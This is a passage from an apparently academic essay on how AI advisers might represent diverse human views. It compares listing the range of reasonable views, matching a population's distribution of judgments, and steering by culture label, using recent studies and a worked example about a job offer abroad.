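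The source material was about 1,200 threads from three Reddit forums on economics, politics and personal conduct, and Reddit's users are not typical of any country. During peer review, Mundada and colleagues reported that the automated matching agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 test pairs and mostly erred by accepting opinions that were related but different. Such errors would inflate all the coverage figures, but they shouldn't produce a drop in coverage when the prompt includes a belief. That drop is a serious problem for advice, because people who ask for it usually say which way they are leaning. "I think I should stay, but my friends say I'm crazy" may get a narrower reply than the bare question would.

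### The missing evidence from other countries

Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible study of Overton pluralism by country or subgroup up to October 2026. Only four of the works they could classify test Overton pluralism, including OvertonBench, Fu and colleagues' training method, and the Reddit study. All four treat their population as a single group.

People around the world wrote the PRISM questions, but only Americans answered them in OvertonBench, which is a large gap for culturally diverse users. A model could score 1 on whether children should look after aging parents and still leave out an answer that is common elsewhere. Perhaps many people in Q would say that the whole family should decide who goes and who stays, and that the user is wrong to treat it as a personal choice. An American survey might not include anyone with that view.

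Users would have trouble noticing that a reasonable view was missing. Unlike a single recommendation, which is plainly one opinion, a list that claims to give the reasonable views looks complete. An adviser that shows everyone this list doesn't have to guess about the individual user, but its developer has to know what people in many places think.

*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* provides the closest evidence. It surveyed representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading models. Models therefore probably leave out part of the range of views in many countries, but the study doesn't show which views are missing or where.

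Having people in more countries rate model-written replies wouldn't be enough to find out what views they hold, since they can't pick a view that none of the replies contains. OvertonBench largely avoids this problem by having participants write their own statements, although for the everyday questions, a language model wrote the statements shown to the first participants who voted.

Wu and Bodhwani propose putting the same contested question to well-sampled groups, collecting several answers from each, and recording which answers each group regards as relevant or defensible. A view would count as a group's own only if members of the group supported it, however typical outsiders thought it was. For the job question, such a study could show whether people in P regard "stay" as defensible even though only 30% of them would choose it. If most did, the local and global windows would be nearly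 the same, and the choice between them would matter much less.

### False balance

Three paragraphs of equal length make three views look equally common or equally well founded. In Q, an answer with 20% support would look equal to one with 60%. A reviewer of the Reddit study similarly objected that its main measure records whether a viewpoint is present but not how common it is, so a few comments can count as much as a popular opinion. Mundada and colleagues answered that most recent work on Overton pluralism leaves out prevalence, and that they tested separately whether models know which opinions are popular. This is a fair defense of a benchmark, but it doesn't help someone who reads the list as advice.

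A better reply is to state the support for each view. The adviser could add a line such as "In a survey in Q, 60% said they would stay, 20% would take the job and 20% would ask for a delay." This short addition corrects the impression that the views have equal support. It also makes the choice of threshold matter somewhat less, because a developer can safely include a less common view if the reader sees how common it is.

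The numbers have to come from surveys. Mundada and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge which of two opinions in a thread about personal conduct was more popular with Reddit's voters. It was right 77.4% of the time, and 71.2% when the prompt included a user's belief. A model that estimates support from memory will therefore sometimes be wrong about which view is more popular, and more often when the user has taken a side. When there is no survey, as will be the case for many questions in many countries, the adviser should say that it doesn't know how common each view is.

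Support figures also don't settle whether a view is right. On a question of values, they show the user how other people judge, which is useful to someone who has to live among them, but 60% support for staying doesn't make staying a duty. The problem is more serious for factual claims, because under the definition of a reasonable answer, a claim can enter the window because many people believe it, even when the evidence for it is weak. If a quarter of people in Q think that parents' health always declines when a child emigrates, the adviser should report the evidence on parents' health as well as how many people hold the belief.

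Models can also make the opposite mistake and hide a real dispute. Fane and Surdeanu, in *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, tested four models on 1,139 disputed factual claims, where the answer depends on whose sources and authorities one recognizes. None of the models reliably acknowledged the dispute, and letting them reason first hurt more than it helped. A developer who worries only about false balance could easily make this problem worse.

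### Whether a list of views is advice

A user who has lain awake for a week over a job offer already knows that some people would go and others would stay. A summary of both positions may not help them at all, and they still have to give the employer an answer.

Habgood-Coote's good adviser can help without recommending anything, but has to address the person's particular situation. A bare list of views doesn't do that. An Overton reply can get closer by connecting each view to the facts that would favor it. Fu and colleagues say that perspectives should come with their trade-offs, uncertainties and some indication of when they apply. For the job question, the AI might explain that staying is easiest to defend if the parents are frail and no one else lives nearby, that taking the job looks better if the offer won't come again, and that a delay only makes sense if the employer would hold the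 post. The user then knows what to find out next, and may only need to call the employer.

That answers the objection for people who are still working the problem out, but not for someone who has done that work and wants a second opinion, because the design as defined can't give one. A reply also has to leave some views out. OvertonBench found 19 viewpoints on one question about firing government workers, and few people would read the case for each. Whoever sets the threshold for inclusion controls which views users never see. A user who has already decided to stay, and only wants help with the letter to the employer, may also find three arguments about the decision intrusive.

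The available studies provide little evidence of how often any of this bothers people. Mundada and colleagues prompted models to list a set number of opinions, which they justified as simulating users who explicitly ask for the range, but the person with the job offer only asked, "Should I?" Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate replies for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and their trained Qwen3-8B averaged 4.73 out of 5, compared with 4.37 for the prompted original. But those ratings came from a model, and all the replies it compared offered many perspectives. A more useful experiment would give people facing a real decision either a range of views or a plain recommendation, and ask them some months later whether it had helped.

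## The case for matching a population's distribution of judgments

A recommendation that suits one user can have bad effects when millions of people receive it. Suppose everyone in P uses the same assistant, and each year one person in ten (an invented rate) adopts whatever it recommends about jobs abroad. If it always recommends taking the job, support for that answer rises from 50% to 55% in the first year and to 83% after ten years, while support for staying falls from 30% to about 10%. If it gives each answer as often as people in P originally did, each answer gains as many people as it loses, and the shares stay at 50/30/20.

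The main argument for distributional pluralism is that a distributional adviser leaves the shares of opinion in a population roughly where they are, so a view that a fifth of people hold still reaches a fifth of users. An adviser steered to Q's majority view would push everyone in Q toward staying, and an Overton adviser that gives three answers equal room might pull the shares toward a third each.

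Varying the recommendation across users also limits the harm when one option is bad. If moving abroad turns out badly for most people who do it, an adviser that recommends it by default has misled nearly everyone who asked, while a distributional adviser that recommends it half the time has misled half of them.

### Whether shared advice makes people more alike

The argument assumes that models give most people similar answers and that those answers change what people think. Decent evidence supports the second assumption, at least in the short run. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 Americans talked with a language model for ten minutes on average, and the conversations shifted their beliefs on a broad range of topics. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that over a billion people use these models and cites several studies in which writing done with a model's help varied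 less across groups.

*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* compared people and 21 models on the same everyday prompts. The models' English answers leaned almost entirely toward secular values and self-expression rather than tradition and security, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

Other evidence of sameness is weaker than it looked. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known claim that models converge on the same ideas in open-ended writing. The original work treated two replies as convergent if their similarity score was above 0.8, but 20% to 32% of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Some convergence remained under a stricter test. The 41% figure doesn't depend on this kind of score, because it comes from judging which values a reply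 favors.

A model might narrow opinion even if it favored no side. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a model instructed to be neutral pulled extreme views in simulated groups toward the middle. No real people took part, so this shows only how narrowing could happen. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), which compares models' advice with an online community's, warns that averaged defaults may gradually displace judgments fitted to the situation, and calls for studies of this effect over time. Long-run homogenization is therefore a plausible risk, but neither paper measures its size.

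### Drawing one answer or reporting the shares

An AI adviser can match a population's distribution of judgments in two ways. It can pick one answer at random, with each answer's probability equal to the share of the population that holds it, and recommend that answer. Or it can tell every user how judgments divide: "In P, 50% would take the job, 30% would stay and 20% would ask for a delay."

The formal definition of distributional pluralism describes a model that draws one answer and is as likely to give each answer as the population is. A reply that reports the share of people who hold each view is closer to an Overton reply with support figures added. But it needs no threshold for including a view, because a view held by 3% of people can appear as 3%.

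For an individual, the draw has a serious cost. Take a random user from P whose own considered view is equally likely to be that of anyone in P. The chance that a drawn answer matches it is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38.

An adviser that always gives P's commonest answer matches the user's view with probability 0.50. In Q, the figures are 0.44 and 0.60. The draw can never do better, whatever the population. If pᵢ is the share of people who give answer i, then

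Σ pᵢ² ≤ max pᵢ,

because the left side is a weighted average of the shares, and an average can't exceed the largest of them. The two are equal only when every answer that anyone gives is equally common.

The overall figure hides who gains and who loses.

| User's own view | Share of P | Match if the adviser always says "take the job" | Match if the adviser draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job | 50% | 100% | 50% |
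| Stay | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Negotiate a delay | 20% | 0% | 20% |

If a model draws answers from the population's distribution of judgments instead of always giving the most common one, then among a million users, 250,000 lose a matching answer and 130,000 gain one. Someone who thinks it unfair that the same half of the population never hears its own view could accept that trade. This fairness concern is a real argument for drawing answers, although steering to each user's stated values would serve the same people without the loss.

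Advice can help users even when it disagrees with what they already think. But when the adviser draws its recommendation at random, the choice has nothing to do with the user, and a friend with the same problem may hear the opposite. The adviser can give good reasons for staying, but it recommended staying to this user because of the draw, not because of those reasons.

Adding details about the case doesn't solve this. Suppose that when the parents are frail and have no one else, people in P divide 10/75/15. A draw from this distribution matches the user 59.5% of the time, up from 38%, but always saying "stay" matches 75% of the time.

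For advice to one person, reporting the share of people who hold each view is a better form of distributional pluralism than giving one answer drawn at random from that distribution. It gives every user the same information and leaves the choice to them, although majority figures can also create social pressure. Random draws make more sense when nobody relies on any single answer, as in a simulated survey.

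### A test on real moral dilemmas

Models are far from matching human judgment on the questions where people disagree most. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, treated moral advice as a distribution-matching problem. They built a test from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, such as refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school, and ask whether they were in the wrong. The dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 user judgments, each with a verdict and a written reason.

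A language model first rewrote the posts, so that the tested models would be less likely to recognize them or to side with the narrator. The researchers then put each dilemma to a model as many times as there were human judgments, and measured

gap = |share of people who found the act acceptable − share of model replies that did|.

The average gap between model and human judgments was 25 percentage points for GPT models and 28 for Claude models. A "council" that pooled the verdicts of several models did best, with a gap of 22. All of them came close to human judgments when people largely agreed. As human opinion approached an even split, the gap grew to about 30 points for the council and 34 for the GPT models, which often returned the same verdict repeatedly. The models also gave a narrower set of reasons than people did. Their ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6%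 of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common.

The proposed remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, varies the values the model reasons from:

1. Count how often each of 60 values appears in people's written reasons, across all the dilemmas.
2. Adjust these frequencies for each topic, so that a family dilemma has its own mix.
3. Draw a separate profile for each reply, consisting of a few values with weights.
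4. Ask the model to judge the dilemma from each profile, and count the verdicts.

For the job question, a profile that puts autonomy first might lead to "take the job," while one that puts care first might lead to "stay." The profiles don't contain the human verdicts, so the model still has to infer a verdict from each set of values.

The method cut the average gap from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. On 300 dilemmas that had not contributed to the list of values, it cut the gap from 24 points to 11. This result is a better guide to how the method would work in practice, and it is still a large improvement.

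The forum is English-speaking and its users chose to comment, so a good match with them is weak evidence of how people in Lagos or Osaka would judge. They were also judging past actions, which are easier to reduce to two verdicts than decisions about what to do next. A single user would never see the improvement, because it exists only across many replies. Russo and colleagues recognize this and propose an Overton-style version for single replies, which merges several profiles into one explanation. In a study, 100 participants found it clearly more pluralistic but preferred it only 51.6% of the time.

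### Why models state shares better than they sample them

To match a distribution by drawing from it, a model must vary its answers in the right proportions, and instruction-tuned models are very bad at this. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to draw 200 times from each stated distribution. One target was 50/30/20, the same as P. The model gave the first answer 98% of the time, the second about 2% and the third about 1%.

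The usual measure of such an error is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Here it was about 0.48. When the researchers asked for the distribution as percentages instead, the average error across five test tasks was 0.03. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had already reported that models are better at describing a distribution than at sampling from it.

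Much of the problem arises in post-training, when developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. Jang and colleagues tracked OLMo-2, whose developers released the model from every stage. Its average error rose from 0.24 before post-training to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after successive stages. Extra training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect in another model family. The narrowing also appeared in a model tuned without RLHF, so the way RLHF turns a majority preference among raters into a near-certain answer can't fully explain it.

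There is a simple way around the sampling failure. The model can write out the shares, and ordinary software can generate the random number and pick the answer. Asking the model to follow a sampling procedure in its own reasoning didn't help, because it had to invent the random number itself, and it is bad at that too. (Asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls.)

Getting the shares right is the harder problem. On 100 American survey questions, the stated shares differed from the real ones by 0.22. This error is less than half that from pooling the answers of 100 simulated people, but it is too large for an adviser that presents the figures as facts.

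*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found that when three models estimated the share of people who would give each answer in the World Values Survey, their estimates were somewhat flatter than real opinion, while the probabilities behind the models' own answers were much too concentrated. Even when the prompt named no country, one model's estimates fit Mongolia better than all but one of the 66 countries and regions in the survey, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian opinion was nearly evenly spread, and so were the model's estimates, which shows that a good score can come from flat guessing. A user in Q might read that people there split 45/30/25 across three answers when the real split is 60/20/20, and conclude that the question is more open there than it is.

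Liu and colleagues also found that on 37% of the questions, models simulating a particular group gave a different answer from the one they said the largest share of that group would choose. An assistant could therefore tell a user that most people in Q would stay, but say "take the job" when asked to reply as a typical person from Q.

### Training models to keep the spread

Developers can restore some of the lost variety through training. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) started with models that had not been through post-training. They collected more than 90 tasks, many with several valid outputs, such as predicting individuals' survey answers. They trained the models on some tasks and kept the rest for testing. Each training text described a task and then gave examples in shuffled order, and the models were scored only on how well they predicted the outputs. When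 several outputs are possible, a model scores best by giving each one a probability that matches its frequency in the data.

Spectrum Tuning, a post-training method, was tested on three model families and seven new datasets. The standard assistant versions were further from the target distributions than the original models in 20 of 21 comparisons. Models retrained with Spectrum Tuning were closer than the originals in 10 comparisons, tied in 10 and further away in one. On questions about global opinion, one model's divergence from the human answers was 0.094 before post-training, 0.270 in the standard assistant version and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning. But the retrained models generally did worse than the standard assistants on ordinary tasks, which is a significant drawback for an assistant that also has to explain visa rules.

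Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, used reinforcement learning instead. The difficulty is that no single reply can be right or wrong about a distribution. They had the model answer the same prompt 64 times and gave each answer the reward

reward = 2 · (target share − share among the other 63 replies).

Suppose the target is P and the model outputs "take the job" 61 times, "stay" twice and "negotiate a delay" once. Each "take the job" answer gets a score of 2 × (0.50 − 60/63), or about −0.90. Each "stay" gets about +0.57, and the one "negotiate a delay" gets +0.40. Training makes the rare answers more likely until the shares match the target.

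On new opinion questions and urn draws, Arabi and colleagues' method removed 80% to 92% of a very small model's error beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance. It removed 56% to 69% when the prompt didn't state each outcome's share and the model had to infer it. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 2.1 points. Arabi and colleagues worked with short lists of possible outcomes and left free-form text, which is how people usually get advice, to future work.

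### Which population to match

Even if a model could match any population's distribution of answers perfectly, its developer would have to choose the population. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match. The candidates include everyone in the world, the product's users and the residents of the user's country. For the job question, a developer might also consider people who have faced the same decision, since their answers could differ from those of people imagining it. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that for many open-ended questions there may be no data on how often people give each answer.

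Any combined population also needs weights. If w_g is the weight of group g, then

P(answer) = Σ w_g · P(answer | group g).

If Q makes up a tenth of the pool, the target for "stay" is 33%, so users from Q hear "stay" about half as often as people in Q would say it. Matching the pool counts Q's judgments in proportion to its size, but most of the users who hear Q's favored answer will be in P.

A model can also match the pooled distribution perfectly while being wrong about the groups in it, for example by swapping the answers of groups P and Q. Wu and Bodhwani use two hypothetical groups of equal size and two possible answers, A and B, to show how large these errors can be.

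| | People (A / B) | Model (A / B) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% / 20% | 20% / 80% | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 20% / 80% | 80% / 20% | 0.6 |
| Both groups together | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0 |

A developer who checks only the bottom row would conclude that the model is flawless. Testing each group separately is the obvious remedy, but small groups give uncertain targets. If 60% of 1,000 respondents in Q say "stay," the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, but for the 50 respondents who are eldest daughters, it is about 14 points. A model that closely matches that subgroup's answers could be reproducing chance variation in who answered the survey. Even with an exact match to the right subgroup, the adviser wouldn't know what a particular eldest daughter thinks.

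### How raters and aggregation rules change the model

Most preference data can't show how people's judgments divide, because only one person rates each prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* therefore introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. Ten ratings give only a rough estimate for any one prompt (a 60% share would have a margin of error of about 30 points), so the data are more useful for finding patterns across prompts than for setting targets for individual ones.

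The researchers also had to make sure that the replies differed enough in their values for raters to disagree about them. When they sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, an average of only 15% of sets included a reply reflecting traditional values. Asking the model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Without that step, a rater who wants a religious answer to a question about grief may see only secular ones.

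The choice of raters affects the model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to gender-related prompts, then trained models that differed only in which group's ratings they used. The effects were modest. Models trained on women's ratings produced replies that scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those from models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives' raised scores for emotional awareness by about 5 points.

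The rule for combining ratings had a larger effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, compared with 0.158 for majority vote and 0.039 for using only the cases where all raters agreed. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The result supports listening to minorities more than matching distributions, because averaging the ratings worked about as well (0.229), and an average discards the spread. Another language model judged the trained models' toxicity, and those scores don't measure whether the models give good advice on questions with no agreed answer.

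### When the majority view is harmful

A distributional adviser reproduces bad views in proportion to how common they are. Suppose a husband asks what to do about his wife's job offer abroad. In some population, 40% would tell him to forbid her to go, 35% to move with her and 25% to try living apart. An adviser that samples its answers in these proportions tells four in ten such husbands to forbid it. Rare views are a problem too. If 1% of people would recommend violence, an adviser consulted by a million such husbands recommends it to 10,000 of them.

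As a remedy, Sorensen and colleagues suggest borrowing the Overton window and excluding unreasonable answers. The adviser then rescales the remaining shares to total 100%. With "forbid her" excluded, "move with her" becomes 35/60, or 58%, and "try living apart" becomes 42%.

Filtering answers through the window works for the rare violent answer, which any sensible support threshold would exclude. But a window based only on public support can't exclude "forbid her", because a view that 40% of people hold passes every plausible threshold. Excluding it takes a separate rule, such as a safety limit, which Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer allows. The developer then has to decide which popular views are unacceptable, a decision that matching the population was partly meant to avoid. The filtered adviser also no longer matches the population, since its total variation distance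 from the original shares is 0.40, the same as the share it removed.

That departure seems worth accepting, since nobody has a right to have their view recommended to other people's husbands. A filter helps less with a view that nearly everyone at the time finds reasonable. An adviser that matched public opinion in 1900 would have told most married women to give up paid work, and its developers would probably have seen nothing to exclude. Matching current opinion protects people from having their views shifted by a machine, but it also gives a view with better arguments only as much influence as its current share of supporters.

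Reporting the shares reduces the danger, because the adviser can say that 40% would forbid the move without recommending that answer, and can add that the decision is also the wife's.

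## Whether a culture label describes the person asking

A steered adviser told only that a user comes from Q has to assume that people from Q tend to share certain values and that this user shares them. An Overton adviser with a global window doesn't need those assumptions, and a distributional adviser makes no claim about what any one person thinks. The dispute over culture labels, such as a country, a language or a religion, is therefore mostly about steering, and surveys can settle much of it.

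### A test for steering

Wu and Bodhwani propose a test that compares a model's answers with a group's real answers, once before steering and once after:

gain in fidelity = D(default answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers)

D is a distance between two sets of shares, such as total variation distance. A positive result means the label moved the model's answers closer to the group's. A large change in the answers doesn't show this by itself, because the label can also move them further from the group's.

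Suppose an unsteered adviser's answers to the job question split 80/10/10, with 80% in favor of taking the job. People in Q split 20/60/20, so the distance is half of 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1, or 0.6. When the prompt says the user is from Q, the adviser's split changes to 10/80/10 and the distance falls by 0.4, to 0.2. But the adviser now recommends staying 80% of the time, when only 60% of people in Q would. This is caricature, which makes groups look more different than their members' answers show. Flattening, the opposite error, makes them look more alike.

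A test on one group at a time can miss both errors. The table adds P and compares two invented ways of steering.

| | Answers for P | Answers for Q | Distance from real answers | Distance between P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50/30/20 | 20/60/20 | | 0.3 |
| No steering | 80/10/10 | 80/10/10 | P 0.3, Q 0.6 | 0 |
| Steering that exaggerates | 70/20/10 | 10/80/10 | P 0.2, Q 0.2 | 0.6 |
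| Steering that flattens | 40/40/20 | 30/50/20 | P 0.1, Q 0.1 | 0.1 |

The flattening version has better fidelity in both populations, but it removes two-thirds of the real difference between them. A developer who wants to preserve cultural differences also has to check the last column.

A culture label helps less with an individual user than these gains suggest. Suppose an assistant serves equal numbers of people from P and Q and tries to guess which answer each would give. Without a label, it does best by always guessing "stay," which is right for 45% of users. With the label, it guesses "take the job" for people from P and "stay" for people from Q, which is right for 55% of users but still wrong for nearly half.

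### How much values vary within a country

Real countries are probably no easier to tell apart than P and Q. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) pooled 558 studies that used the scales of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who compared work-related values across countries. They found that about 80% of the variation in values lay within countries. Knowing someone's country therefore reduces the typical error in guessing their score by only about a tenth, to √0.80, or 0.89, of its former size.

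Political attitudes also vary more within countries than between them. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) placed 1.14 million people on common scales. After corrections for measurement error and differences between surveys, 76% of the variation in social liberalism, 88% in economic views and 58% in commitment to democracy was within countries. Religion, age, gender, education and income were only weakly related to attitudes, and rarely in the same direction in two countries. A religious label that helps an AI adviser in one country could therefore mislead it in another.

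Some culture labels are also better guides to a person's views than others. Israel and South Korea have nearly the same average on social liberalism, but Ibrahim and colleagues found opinion more than two and a half times as spread out in Israel. An adviser that guesses the national average would make much larger mistakes about Israelis than about South Koreans.

The job question may be one of the better cases for a country label. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three international datasets and found more consensus than disagreement across countries. Only conformity values fit the view of culture as a system of meanings shared within a country. Schwartz's theory of values counts honoring one's parents and elders as part of conformity, so a person's country may be a better guide to their view of family duty than to most of their other values.

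There is also a case for using country over other demographic labels. Taras and colleagues acknowledge that schools, media and political institutions mostly stop at national borders. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) used World Values Survey data from 59 countries and found that country separated people's values better than gender, age, education or income. Taras and colleagues instead suggest that it may make more sense to talk about the cultures of professions and social classes. The two analyses used different surveys, and neither shows which label would work best for advice about parents.

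People seem to notice disagreement most in the culture they know. In *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026), 200 participants from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States read short scenarios in which a local norm conflicted with someone's personal preference. In one, the Indian custom of waiting for the host conflicted with a wish to eat while the food was hot. Participants made 4,098 judgments about what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. The scenario's country was the strongest predictor of whether they followed the norm, but participants agreed with each other least about scenarios set in their own country.

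The six language models in the study, by contrast, were least willing to let someone set a local norm aside when both people in the scenario came from the same country, even though locals were the most divided about those norms. The study covers only 63 scenarios, many of them about etiquette, and each allowed only two choices. The result is still a reason to distrust an adviser that has learned about Q mainly from what outsiders write.

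### What models do with a label

Even a label that predicts people's values is useless if the model misrepresents what people with that label think. The one-line persona in Zhao and colleagues' tests barely changed the answers. Other studies have found larger changes, often in the wrong direction.

In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models answer a values survey and a personality test as 300 simulated people per country. They measured how far each country's answers were from the average across countries, then divided that distance by the corresponding distance for real respondents. A score of 100% means the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones do.

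Prompts that gave only the country scored between 184% and 501%, which is strong caricature. Prompts with a detailed persona, including personality, beliefs and lifestyle, scored between 14% and 59%, which is flattening. Yet the detailed personas were usually closest to each country's real answers, like the flattening version in the table above. Some of this flattening comes from the study's design, which drew the personas' traits from a fixed list regardless of country. The score also doesn't account for direction, so a model that swapped two countries' answers could still get 100%.

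Chae and colleagues also calculated the error of a hypothetical model that ignores country and gives all six countries in the values survey the same average of the real human answers. By their measure, its error would be 9.3% of the tested models' median error. Better knowledge of what people in general think would therefore have helped these models far more than better knowledge of how countries differ.

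*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) applied a version of the fidelity test to 23 open-weight models. The models rated how polite, intimate or offensive English texts were, first with no label and then as a member of a group defined by race, gender, age or education. In instruction-tuned models, which are trained to act as assistants, the label moved ratings slightly closer to those of White raters and further from those of Black and Asian raters. On offensiveness, Black raters scored texts 0.052 above the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the matching label raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women's ratings differed from the average by only 0.003, but the label "woman" raised the models' scores by 0.039.

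Before instruction tuning, the same models moved toward every group when they received its label. This suggests that the harm comes from how developers train assistants, and that developers might be able to fix it. Making models larger probably won't be enough, since larger models matched people's ratings better overall but gained no more from the labels.

Borah and colleagues also got mixed results when they gave models a participant's country, age and gender. The gap between how often a model favored personal preference and how often the participants did fell from 0.278 to 0.217 for OLMo and from 0.188 to 0.146 for Qwen, but rose from 0.092 to 0.128 for DeepSeek. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), five models answered as members of demographic groups, and two of them were further from those groups' opinions than random answers were.

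Results also depend on how the model learns the label. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) warn in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* against drawing conclusions from a single cue to identity, especially a very explicit one that real users would seldom give. An assistant might therefore respond differently to a user who says "I'm from Q" than to the same user writing in Q's language.

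Most of these studies used small or older models, and current ones may describe the world's cultures more accurately. But their accuracy probably still varies by country. Jian and colleagues found that models simulated the values of people in richer, more technologically advanced countries more accurately.

### Minorities within minorities

Even if a model could predict exactly how opinion in Q divides, its advice could still fail people there who disagree with the majority. Political philosophers have debated a similar problem, called "minorities within minorities," since the 1990s.

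Will Kymlicka argued in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) that people need a secure culture to make meaningful choices, so a liberal state may give minority cultures special rights. He accepted rights that protect a group from the decisions of the larger society, but rejected rights that let a group restrict its own members' basic freedoms. Susan Moller Okin replied in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) that this distinction doesn't account for the home, where a family can narrow a daughter's choices without any formal rule. She also argued that the people who speak for a culture are often its older men.

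Azizah al-Hibri objected that Okin viewed other cultures from the outside and paid too little attention to what the women in them say. In *Dislocating Cultures* (1997), Uma Narayan had already argued that what outsiders take for a culture's tradition is often one side of a dispute within it. Neither Okin nor these critics gives an adviser much reason to follow a culture's dominant norm. If Okin is right, the norm may mainly serve the people with power in the family, and if Narayan is right, an adviser who calls it "the culture's view" is taking a side in a dispute among the culture's own members.

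Suppose young women make up a tenth of Q and divide 50/30/20 on the job question, as people in P do. An adviser that matches Q perfectly, at 20/60/20, is 0.3 away from these women. The unsteered adviser, at 80/10/10, is also 0.3 away, so perfect steering gains them nothing. The adviser that caricatures Q, at 10/80/10, is 0.5 away, so the unsteered adviser would serve them better. Yet in a test on Q as a whole, the caricaturing adviser would still score 0.4 better than the unsteered one.

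Migrants fit labels badly for a different reason. Someone who moved from Q to P ten years ago could count as either, and may have moved partly to get away from Q's norms. The point about norms applies to some extent to everyone who asks the job question, because people in Q who have an offer from abroad have usually applied for one. A survey of all of Q therefore probably overstates how many people with such offers think they should stay.

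One possible remedy is to use finer labels, such as "young woman from Q." Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, tested this with survey answers from 2,012 people in Singapore. They defined 98 subgroups by sex, age, ethnicity, religion and pairs of these, and had models predict each subgroup's most common answer to each of 214 questions. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, was right 57.4% of the time. Seven small open models averaged 45%. Training them on some subgroups raised their accuracy on unseen combinations by 17.4 percentage points.

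The improvement was uneven. Training narrowed the relative gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served subgroups, but it widened the gap in how far off the predictions were. Before training, models did better with young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. The subgroups that started out worst often didn't gain the most. On 49 of the 214 questions, all the subgroups had the same most common answer, so finer labels couldn't have improved the predictions there.

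Finer labels can still hide disagreement within a group. Tan and colleagues point out that training on the most common answer may silence minorities within a subgroup. A model that always answers "stay" for Q would score 100% on a test that accepts only the most common answer, although 40% of people in Q disagree. Each added label also leaves fewer survey respondents to check the model against.

The philosopher Chandran Kukathas argued that the freedom to leave a group is the main protection its dissenters need. Okin answered that the people with the most reason to leave often have the least means to do so. Rejecting steered advice is much easier than leaving a community, since users don't have to follow the advice and can ask for another view. But this option helps only users who know that the assistant has adapted its advice to a label.

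### Why ignoring culture is not neutral

Defenders of culture labels can reply that an assistant given no label still favors some cultures. Kymlicka argued similarly that a state can avoid having an official religion but has to run its schools and courts in some language, and that this choice favors one culture over others. An assistant that ignores where users come from gives everyone its default, which leaned individualist in Jeripity Venkata's audit of commercial assistants. Occhipinti and colleagues found that, without any label, every instruction-tuned model's ratings were closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters, and closer to those of college graduates than to those of people with less education.

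The default is biased, as this reply says, but that doesn't make the label accurate. In Occhipinti and colleagues' tests, the default served Black raters poorly, and instruction-tuned models served them even worse when given the label. Developers can correct a biased default in other ways, such as showing the range of views or asking users what they value.

A label can also be useful even if it doesn't describe the user's own values. After research found that values vary far more within countries than between them, Schwartz (2014) proposed in *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture* that culture be treated as the system of norms that underlies how a society works, whether or not its members personally share them. On this view, "Q" describes the user's surroundings. The adviser could mention that relatives will probably expect the user to stay, and help plan for that conversation,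 without assuming that the user agrees with them. This seems to be the safest use of a culture label, and it helps users who dissent from their culture's norms at least as much as other users.

### Asking users for their values

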